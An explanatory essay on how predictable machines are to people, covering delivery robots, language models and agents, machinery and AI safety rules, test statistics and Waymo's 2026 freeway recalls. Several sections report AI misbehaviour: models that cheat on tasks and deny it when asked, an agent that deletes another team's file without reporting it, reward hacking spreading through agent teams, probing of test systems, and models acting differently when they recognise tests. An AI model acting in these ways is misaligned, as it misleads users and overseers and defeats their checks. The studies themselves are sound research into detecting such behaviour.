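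Some machines already anticipate or adapt to people in simple ways. Waymo's cars estimate whether a pedestrian means to cross. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, the bot gradually lowered its earnings target as people defected, and lowered it further when people knew they were playing with a bot. A lower target made the bot less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so people's low opinion of it was partly self-fulfilling.

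A machine can also benefit when people misread it. Suppose the robot always brakes at the last moment but first creeps forward as if it won't. Whenever this makes the porter think the chance that it will yield is below 91 per cent, the porter waits and the robot gains 1. The trick stops working once the porter sees through it, so a maker who cared only about delivery times would want the porter to stay fooled. In the 2019 experiment, people cooperated with the bot about ten percentage points more often when they mistook it for a human, although the researchers, not the bot, had misled them.

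This makes a good record weaker evidence. Suppose the porter thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the robot always yields and a 10 per cent chance that it yields at random half the time. If it then yields ten times in a row, the chance that it is the random kind falls to about 0.01 per cent, and the porter can safely go.

The 10 per cent could instead be the chance that the robot is strategic, yielding only until it has something important to gain by going. Both kinds of robot would have yielded on all ten quiet mornings, so the chance that this one is strategic is still 10 per cent, and would be after a thousand such meetings. When the robot has an urgent delivery, the porter can be only 90 per cent sure that it will yield, just short of the 91 per cent needed. Language models that behave differently when they detect a test pose the same problem.

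People can play this trick too, but the robot may have an advantage. Its makers can pool what every robot in the fleet learns about people, whereas the porter has only personal experience and word of mouth. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that people adapted more slowly than the best language model when an opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma changed strategy. It also found that models often adjusted in ways that exploited the opponent, though it tested only ten people. In Anwar and Georgalos's much larger experiment, however, the human almost always defected first.

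The 10 per cent is only an illustration, and a porter who put the chance of a strategic robot at 1 per cent could go ahead. But the porter would need a basis for that lower figure other than the number of uneventful mornings, such as knowledge of how the robot works or what its makers stand to gain. The porter could also learn from seeing the robot wait even when it was late with urgent medicines. That one meeting would be better evidence than a thousand in which the robot had no reason to push on.

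## How well can people predict systems built on language models?

The delivery robot can't reach the doorway faster than its wheels allow, even if it has been waiting for the right moment to barge through. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it, has no such physical limits for people to rely on. If the hospital gives the porter a chatbot that answers questions about procedures, no change in speed or direction will warn the porter of a wrong answer. The chatbot's text box looks the same whether the question is about laundry or drug doses, and it can reply to either with almost any sequence of words. It may also reply differently if the porter asks the same question twice.

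Language models also run as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by running code, editing files or browsing websites. An agent's tools give some idea of what it can do, but if one of them can run any program, knowing the list rules out very few actions.

People therefore use other cues: how the system answered earlier questions, how fluent and sure it sounds, what reasons it gives, and what a human expert who gave the same answers could do. These cues work fairly well with human colleagues. For example, a nurse who can explain the infection-control rules in detail can almost certainly tell a clean sheet from a soiled one.

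### Generalising from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, surveyed people to learn how seeing a language model's answer to one question changed their predictions about another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic.

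For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates did not change, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed more likely to change them. A statistical analysis of the responses suggested that people were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour made people more likely to doubt the language model's knowledge of chemistry, while a correct answer told them little about it.

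People who can answer the hard questions in a subject can normally answer the easy ones, so it is sensible to expect a person who gets a hard question right to get an easier one right too. The language models of the time often didn't fit this pattern. Llama-2, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football problem but failed at another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second one right.

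Such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. If people choose which questions to give a model *f*, its performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of those questions that are *x*, and *t* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one chatbot can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Someone who understands the first chatbot gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. Someone who decides that the second is "good at maths" and gives it equal amounts of all three gets wrong answers a third of the time.

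Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models, using a statistical model to estimate what people would believe about each. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, and last when each wrong answer counted 99 times as much. They concluded that people become overconfident about the most capable models, but the evidence for a difference between models is thin. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, a model's score was roughly the average chance of failure that people would give it on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 scored 38 per cent and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 39 per cent. Both scores are notably low, since people would have given either model about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding on questions it got wrong.

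All eight models are now obsolete. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests whether newer ones still follow an instruction when its wording or details change slightly. On instructions about the number of words in the answer, GPT-5 succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the standard test and 88 per cent when it had to get every variant in a set right. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the figures were 83 and 40 per cent. So a user who had seen GPT-5 follow one such instruction could be at most 92 per cent sure (88/96) that it would follow all the variants. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was 48 per cent.

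One good answer was therefore much stronger evidence about the best model of 2025 than about a weaker one. But users of a model that is right 96 per cent of the time see only one mistake in every 25 answers, so they learn more slowly what kinds of questions it gets wrong.

### Sounding sure

People also judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared 301 people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability that the model assigned to those answers internally, which ordinary users don't see. Each participant saw 40 questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

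One way to score such estimates is to take a right answer and a wrong one at random and check which has the higher confidence. Guessing would rate the right answer higher half the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78 per cent for GPT-4o. People who read the models' standard explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 or 60 per cent of the time. These participants were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Participants who were used to easier questions may have expected the models to do better.

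In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the model's explanations and whether they began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong. When the researchers reanalysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong.

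That result suggests a simple remedy, having models state how confident they are, but this would work only if their stated confidence matched their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that newer models are still overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest, so users would get too much reassurance on the questions where they most needed a warning.

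*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do. Asking the models to explain their ratings made the ratings more consistent but did not remove the bias. To use illustrative figures, a chatbot might write "side effects are unlikely" to mean a 25 per cent risk, and a reader might take it to mean 15 per cent. The reader would then misunderstand the model's estimate, whether or not that estimate was correct. Giving a number would avoid this misunderstanding but would not correct the model's overconfidence.

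A friendly tone can mislead people about a model's reliability. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models before and after training to sound warmer. The original models were wrong in 4 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the task, and the training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. On medical questions, the increase was 8.6 points. A patient who takes a caring reply as a sign of good medical advice would put more trust in the less accurate model, at least among models with this kind of training.

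### Do stated reasons help?

People can use a chatbot's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to other questions. Suppose the chatbot says that soiled linen must go in the service lift "because the passenger lifts are for patients". The porter can infer that it would say the same about bins. If it then says that bins may go in either lift, the explanation has made the porter's prediction worse. Researchers can test whether explanations help people predict answers by showing them one answer with its reasons and asking them to predict the answer to a different question.

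In Schuff and colleagues' study of a restaurant-review program, explanations had a clearer effect on how predictable people found the program than on how well they predicted it. Those explanations were heatmaps that showed how the program reached its decisions, but a language model's explanation is more text from the same model and can leave out whatever produced the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people with an easier task than prediction, judging the answer that each explanation supported. Longer explanations did not help. They might still help people predict a chatbot's other answers, since a bad reason may reveal a mistake that the chatbot will make again. But people would have to notice that the reason was bad, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do that. In the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model's answer 82 per cent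 of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of those cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent.

Asking a model afterwards what it did may not work either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating in its tests as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute detected the cheating by having another model review each system's full record of reasoning and actions. That record gives a supervisor who can read it better evidence than the agent's own account does.

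### Systematic and incoherent failures

People can learn to anticipate an agent's failures only if the failures follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far they do, by running models on the same question at least 30 times and dividing the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is error that the model repeats from run to run, and variance is error that changes between runs. The researchers use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

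Suppose an agent fails on 20 per cent of its runs across the hospital's clerical tasks. If it always fails on one fifth of the tasks, such as those with American-style dates, and never on the rest, all its error is bias. A clerk who spots the pattern can do those tasks by hand. If the agent instead fails on one run in five at every task, then with success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is then 80 per cent. A clerk who knows the exact failure rate of every task would still have an average Brier penalty of 0.16, equal to the variance, and more experience with the same tasks cannot reduce it.

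Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Even among repeated runs of a single problem, the longer runs were more incoherent than the shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. So the pattern could be only partly due to hard problems taking longer and leading to more erratic mistakes. A supervisor can easily see how long an agent's run is, and might treat an unusually long one as a reason to check the result instead of relying on what the agent did last time.

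In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, where the results were noisy, incoherence stayed level or rose with size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compares small open models with a stronger one, position by position in the text. Variance made up 31 per cent of the squared disagreement for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49 per cent for one with 14 billion. These are shares, so they can rise while a model makes fewer mistakes overall. A user of the larger model might therefore meet fewer failures but find a greater proportion of them impossible to predict.

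Averaging several attempts reduces incoherence. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged, so ten answers cut it to about a tenth, while bias stayed the same. Averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Their results are weaker evidence about agents that pursue the wrong goal. They used tasks with clear right answers and, in their judgement, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers wanted. With such a mismatch, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Cheating is the obvious case to examine, because training that rewards passing a check can also reward passing it without doing the task properly.

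### Does experience with one model carry over to another?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, lists how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The testers run 25 such scenarios repeatedly and average the results to get each model's cheating rate.

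The models cheated in anywhere from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent of runs. The table shows the average Brier penalty for someone who learns the exact rate of the model that cheated least over months of work, switches to another model, and still forecasts a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating in every run. It also shows the penalty for forecasting the new model's true rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) | Penalty when expecting 0.8% | Penalty when expecting the true rate |
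|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Moving between the two OpenAI models doesn't harm a user's predictions, but a user who moves to Gemini 3.8 Flash does far worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50 per cent, which gives a penalty of 0.25. The developer's name isn't a safe guide, since the three Google models differ almost eightfold. Conduct also changes between versions. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement also made users' experience of the older model out of date.

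Even a user who knows a model's true average can't tell from it whether the cheating is systematic. To find out, the user needs the results for each scenario and some reason to think their own tasks resemble Gray Swan's.

Giving an unfamiliar agent clear rules may not make it predictable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a rule against it, the models cheated 33 per cent of the time. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut this to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more with anti-cheating instructions than without. The form of cheating also shifted from searching the web for published solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test, so a supervisor who watched only for suspicious web searches would have missed the probing.

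### The influence of other agents

An agent's behavior can change even when the model and its rules stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, so agents could pass it only by cheating. The instructions told them not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

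Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' programs and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. In these teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

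The record helps a forecaster in the same way as the amber lamp on the delivery robot. If half the agents can see an accepted cheat, someone who reads the record and knows both rates gets an average Brier penalty of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for someone who knows only that about half the agents cheat. The agents are therefore quite predictable from the record, but the person who set the task may never look at it. Anyone who had tested the model alone and expected a cheating rate of 7 per cent would have been badly wrong about the team.

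Small details of the set-up also affected how often agents cheated. Among agents with no team record to copy from, adding one sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents that copied a cheat often said they did so because a teammate's had been accepted. Vaid tested this explanation by changing only the label on an identical cheat. Agents copied it far more often when the label read "accepted", which supported the reason they had given.

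The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A ranking of models from one setting may therefore not hold in another.

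It's also unclear how far the results extend beyond these experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Even among these tasks, results from one did not always carry over to another. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 per cent of the rest, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

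### Models that recognise tests

Most of what people know about an agent before they use it comes from tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of this substantially more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its own alignment tests show about how a model behaves outside them.

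Recognising a test does not by itself mean behaving differently in it. If a model does behave differently, though, its test results depend on how often it recognises the test. Let *r* be the share of tests that it recognises, *c*₁ its cheating rate when it recognises a test, and *c*₂ its rate when it does not. The rate that testers observe is

$$c_{\text{test}} = r\,c_1 + (1 - r)\,c_2$$

Suppose an agent cheats in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 10 per cent of both unrecognised tests and real tasks. If it recognises a fifth of its tests, testers will observe cheating in 8.2 per cent of them, which is close to the rate in real tasks. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises nine tests in ten, testers will observe cheating in 1.9 per cent. The successor appears to cheat less than a quarter as often, but it still cheats in 10 per cent of users' tasks.

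More tests of the same kind would measure the 1.9 per cent more precisely, but they would not show how often cheating happens in real work. A user who forecasts 1.9 per cent for real work would have an average logarithmic score of about −0.41, compared with −0.33 for someone who knew the true rate. That small difference in score corresponds to expecting 19 cases of cheating in 1,000 tasks and getting about 100.

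## How is predictability assessed for the conditions a machine is expected to meet?

Even a machine that behaves the same way in tests as in use can surprise people, because its makers can't test it everywhere. Suppose they tried the delivery robot in a hundred corridors and none had a white wall. They would not learn that its camera can't distinguish white linen from white paint. Safety engineers have a procedure for choosing which conditions to test and for dealing with the ones they missed. For the delivery robot, it would go roughly like this:

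1. Define the operating conditions. The makers write down where the robot will work, who will be there and what it will do, such as carrying medicines along level, lit corridors at up to one metre per second.
2. List foreseeable misuse and disturbances. Children will ride on the robot, staff will pile linen over its lamp, someone will mop the floor and the power will fail.
3. Set limits on its behaviour, such as a top speed near people and a minimum distance from them.
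4. Test whether it keeps to those limits, both in ordinary conditions and in the listed ones.
5. Monitor it in use, recording near misses as well as collisions, and add any new problems to the list.
6. Restrict or withdraw it if it can't handle a condition that it will keep meeting. Barring it from one corridor may be enough.

The early steps follow ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery, published in 2010. Designers first define the limits of a machine's use, space and lifetime. They then identify its hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm could be, and decide which risks to reduce. They should remove a hazard by design if they can, add guards or sensors if they can't, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the rest. The risk that remains after these steps is called the residual risk.

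People's ability to anticipate a machine plays a modest role in this order. A sign warning that the robot may reverse without notice is the last resort because it protects only those who read it, remember it and move in time.

### What makers have to foresee

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, makes similar steps compulsory. It will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use not intended in the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour".

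The law requires makers to anticipate how people will behave, even if those people cannot predict what the machine will do. ISO 12100 gives examples of behaviour to expect, including reflexes when something goes wrong, carelessness, children's behaviour and taking the line of least resistance. A porter who cuts in front of a robot because it always brakes is an example of the last. Experiments have shown that people exploit cooperative machines, so a maker could hardly call the porter's behaviour unforeseeable.

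The EU's AI Act defines foreseeable misuse more broadly, also covering misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu). If the hospital's scheduling program started sending the delivery robot across an icy car park, the definition would apply even though nobody had decided to misuse the robot.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a continuous process for high-risk AI systems (quoted at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the intended use, and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also evaluate risks that monitoring reveals after sale, and take suitable measures. They must judge the residual risk acceptable and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they chose beforehand. The Act does not give a figure for an acceptable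 failure rate.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards.

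The requirements for high-risk AI in machines will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission still has to write them. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), this regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

### Machines that change, and machines that announce their plans

The Machinery Regulation already contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as robots that keep learning after sale. Makers must assess any hazards from the machine's intended evolution that they can foresee when they put it on the market. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and to record data about its safety decisions and keep that data for a year. The rules also forbid changing settings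 in ways that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning.

A fixed movement space is useful to the porter because it stays the same whatever the robot learns. The duty to foresee how a machine will evolve is harder to meet. Van Lier and colleagues argue that designers of open-ended learning robots face unknowns as well as ordinary uncertainty, since they can't predict what the robot will learn, what people will use it for or how it will change its surroundings. They consider it risky to rely on simulated scenarios because nobody knows how probable the scenarios are.

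The regulation also comes close to requiring predictability directly. Where relevant, makers must adapt a self-evolving machine so that it clearly indicates to operators what it will do next and why. But the regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The porter does none of these things, so the duty doesn't cover him or her. The duty is also one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort and stress under the intended conditions of use, so it is a weak basis for requiring the robot to indicate its next actions and the reasons for them during a power cut.

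Other rules give bystanders more protection. Makers must adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress to people who, like the porter, share a space with the machine without working with it. If neither the operator nor the control system can make sure the danger zone is clear, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts, early enough for people to leave.

### Failures without a fault

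ISO 12100 began with machines that hurt people mainly through moving parts, but an automated vehicle can also cause harm by misunderstanding what it detects. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses this under the term "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. If the delivery robot were a road vehicle, the standard would cover its trouble with white linen but not its jammed wheel.

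The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. Engineers try to reduce the number of hazardous situations, both known and unknown. They can improve the vehicle or keep it away from the known ones, but they have to search for the unknown ones, for example by testing unusual combinations of conditions or driving long distances in varied traffic. This search has no natural end, so they need some argument for stopping.

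### How far away is far enough?

For an industrial robot arm, the limit can be a distance. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, received a new edition in 2025, which took in an earlier specification for robots that work near people. One of its methods is to monitor the gap between a person and the arm and stop the arm before they can touch. In simplified form, the smallest permissible gap is

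$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C + Z$$

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the arm and *v*ᵣ is the arm's speed towards the person. *T*ᵣ is the time the system takes to react, *T*ₛ is the time the arm then takes to stop, and *d*ₛ is the distance it covers while stopping. *C* allows for a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, that gets past the sensor before the sensor responds. *Z* allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the arm. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, *v*ₕ is assumed to be 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

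Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at one metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3. The worker, moving at 1.6 metres per second, could cover 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot arm covers 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 while braking. Adding 0.85 metres for the worker's outstretched arm and 0.10 for measurement error gives a total of 1.84 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds with the same braking strength.

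| Arm's speed (m/s) | Worker's movement (m) | Arm's movement (m) | Fixed allowances (m) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 2.0 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.87 |

The calculation assumes that the worker walks straight at the arm and never slows down. It therefore protects even people who have not noticed the arm, as long as the sensors detect them and the brakes work.

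The worker may still find the arm hard to predict, because the boundary is invisible and moves outwards as the arm speeds up. Someone who bends down for a dropped screw two metres away may see the arm keep moving and then suddenly stop. Projecting the boundary onto the floor would make the stops easier to anticipate, but it would not make the arm safer.

### Testing the machine and testing people

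Engineers can show that a machine stays within its limits by measuring the machine, but to show that people can anticipate it, they also have to test people. A robot could pass either test and fail the other. If it stopped at random either one or two metres from a porter, it would never break a one-metre limit, but nobody could predict where it would stop. If it hit every trolley, it would fail the first test, but porters who worked with it regularly would soon learn to expect the collisions.

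The random robot would do little harm, because the porter doesn't need to know which distance it will choose. Tighter limits on a machine generally leave people with less to predict. But limits on distance and speed don't prevent every problem. At the narrow doorway, the robot may stay a metre from the porter and still leave both of them waiting.

A test of anticipation could use the same list of conditions as the test of limits. For example, researchers could stop each encounter two seconds before the doorway, while a porter with a loaded trolley still has time to brake. They could then ask the participant what the robot will do and score the answer, given as a percentage forecast. They would need separate results for porters and first-time visitors, and for a hidden lamp, a wet floor and a power cut. They would also need many participants, because each visitor can be tested as a first-time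 visitor only once.

The safety texts described here give detailed methods for the first kind of test, but mostly address the second through warnings, displays and instructions. A maker can therefore follow the separation formula exactly without asking visitors what they expect the arm to do next.

### What 3,000 successful trials can prove

Suppose the delivery robot gives way in every one of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest rate they can't rule out is

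$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 trials, this is just under 0.001, so a test with no failures shows that the robot fails in fewer than about one meeting in 1,000. If it meets 200 people a day, it could still fail once every five days. If the robot fails once during testing, testers would need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim.

For very rare harms, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. In the United States, there is a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show by driving alone that a new car is no more deadly, its makers would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death.

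The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose one meeting in 100 involves white linen in front of a white wall, and the robot fails in a fifth of those. Its overall failure rate is then 0.2 per cent, twice the limit the test was meant to establish. If testers sampled 3,000 meetings at random from ordinary hospital life, about 30 would involve this combination, and the testers would almost certainly see a failure. They would see none if they ran all 3,000 in a test corridor with green walls.

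Even a representative set of trials without a failure is weak evidence about any one rare condition. If the robot passed all 3,000 trials, including the 30 with white linen, the testers could claim only that it fails in fewer than about 10 per cent of encounters with white linen. They would do better to test that condition separately and many times, but they can do so only if it is on their list.

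The assumption that trials are independent is also hard to meet. Running the same encounter 3,000 times mostly shows that the robot responds the same way each time. Testing 3,000 robots with the same software has a similar problem, since a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse them all. A software update may change the failure rate, so earlier trials no longer give the same assurance. And if a machine can recognise when it is being tested, as some language models can, trials that look artificial may measure only its behaviour under test.

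### A competent human driver as the yardstick

A limit such as a minimum distance doesn't suit traffic, where cars routinely pass within a metre or two of each other, so the UN's vehicle regulations compare the machine with a human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable.

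In the model for a car cutting in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the modelled driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving that uses the same kind of driver as its standard.

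The comparison with a competent driver helps people outside the car, who already have expectations about how such drivers behave. But the model in Regulation No. 157 covers only a few situations, such as another car cutting in or braking. It measures whether the system avoids a collision, not whether the driver behind could tell that the car was about to brake. It also gives no reaction time for understanding a police officer's wave.

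### Closed lanes and hand signals

Roadworks close freeway lanes all the time, and police officers often direct traffic by hand. Both are clearly foreseeable, but in 2026 Waymo's robotaxis handled them badly enough to lose access to California's freeways. (The United States does not apply the UN regulations, so the company answers to federal recall rules and state permits.)

Waymo expands in stages, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Its cars still had trouble with closed lanes in service. In May, a robotaxi drove a couple through a freeway construction zone in San Francisco with police in pursuit (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo suspended freeway rides. In June, it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles after its cars had entered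 highway work zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). Some of the cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Closed lanes were a known hazard from then on. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, and its cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's new recall documents, which list eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November. Wilkins reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

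The days in between were too few to show whether the update worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, three days would pass without an incident about half the time, even if the update had changed nothing. Waymo would have needed two weeks without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all, assuming the cars drove as much as before and met as many closures.

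On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesperson who called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. As recent examples, the DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's report places them in the following week, which fits the three cars in the recall.

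In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a robotaxi that tried to pass police during a traffic break, in which patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back and clear the road ahead for a crew. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and was confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. The robotaxi kept trying to go around them until an officer swerved in front of it. There was no collision, but a competent and careful driver would not have tried to pass, and a crew clearing debris ahead would have had no reason to expect a car.

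Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide and filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had not finished a remedy for closed lanes and knew of no collisions or injuries from them.

The second recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Human drivers would usually assume that an officer who disappears behind a bus is still there. It is easy to foresee that someone will walk or drive between a car and an officer, but test plans can easily include officers directing traffic and blocked views, both ordinary events, without combining them. Waymo finished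 updating its software to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways is a crude remedy, but it makes them highly predictable in one respect, because road workers on California freeways no longer have to guess whether the cars will respect the cones. Maxwell (2026) recounts in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that Waymo had used the same approach after cars drove into floodwater, restricting operations in severe weather. A software fix that leaves the cars on the road requires much more evidence that it works. In November, federal regulators began examining why Waymos kept passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after the company said it had installed a remedy.

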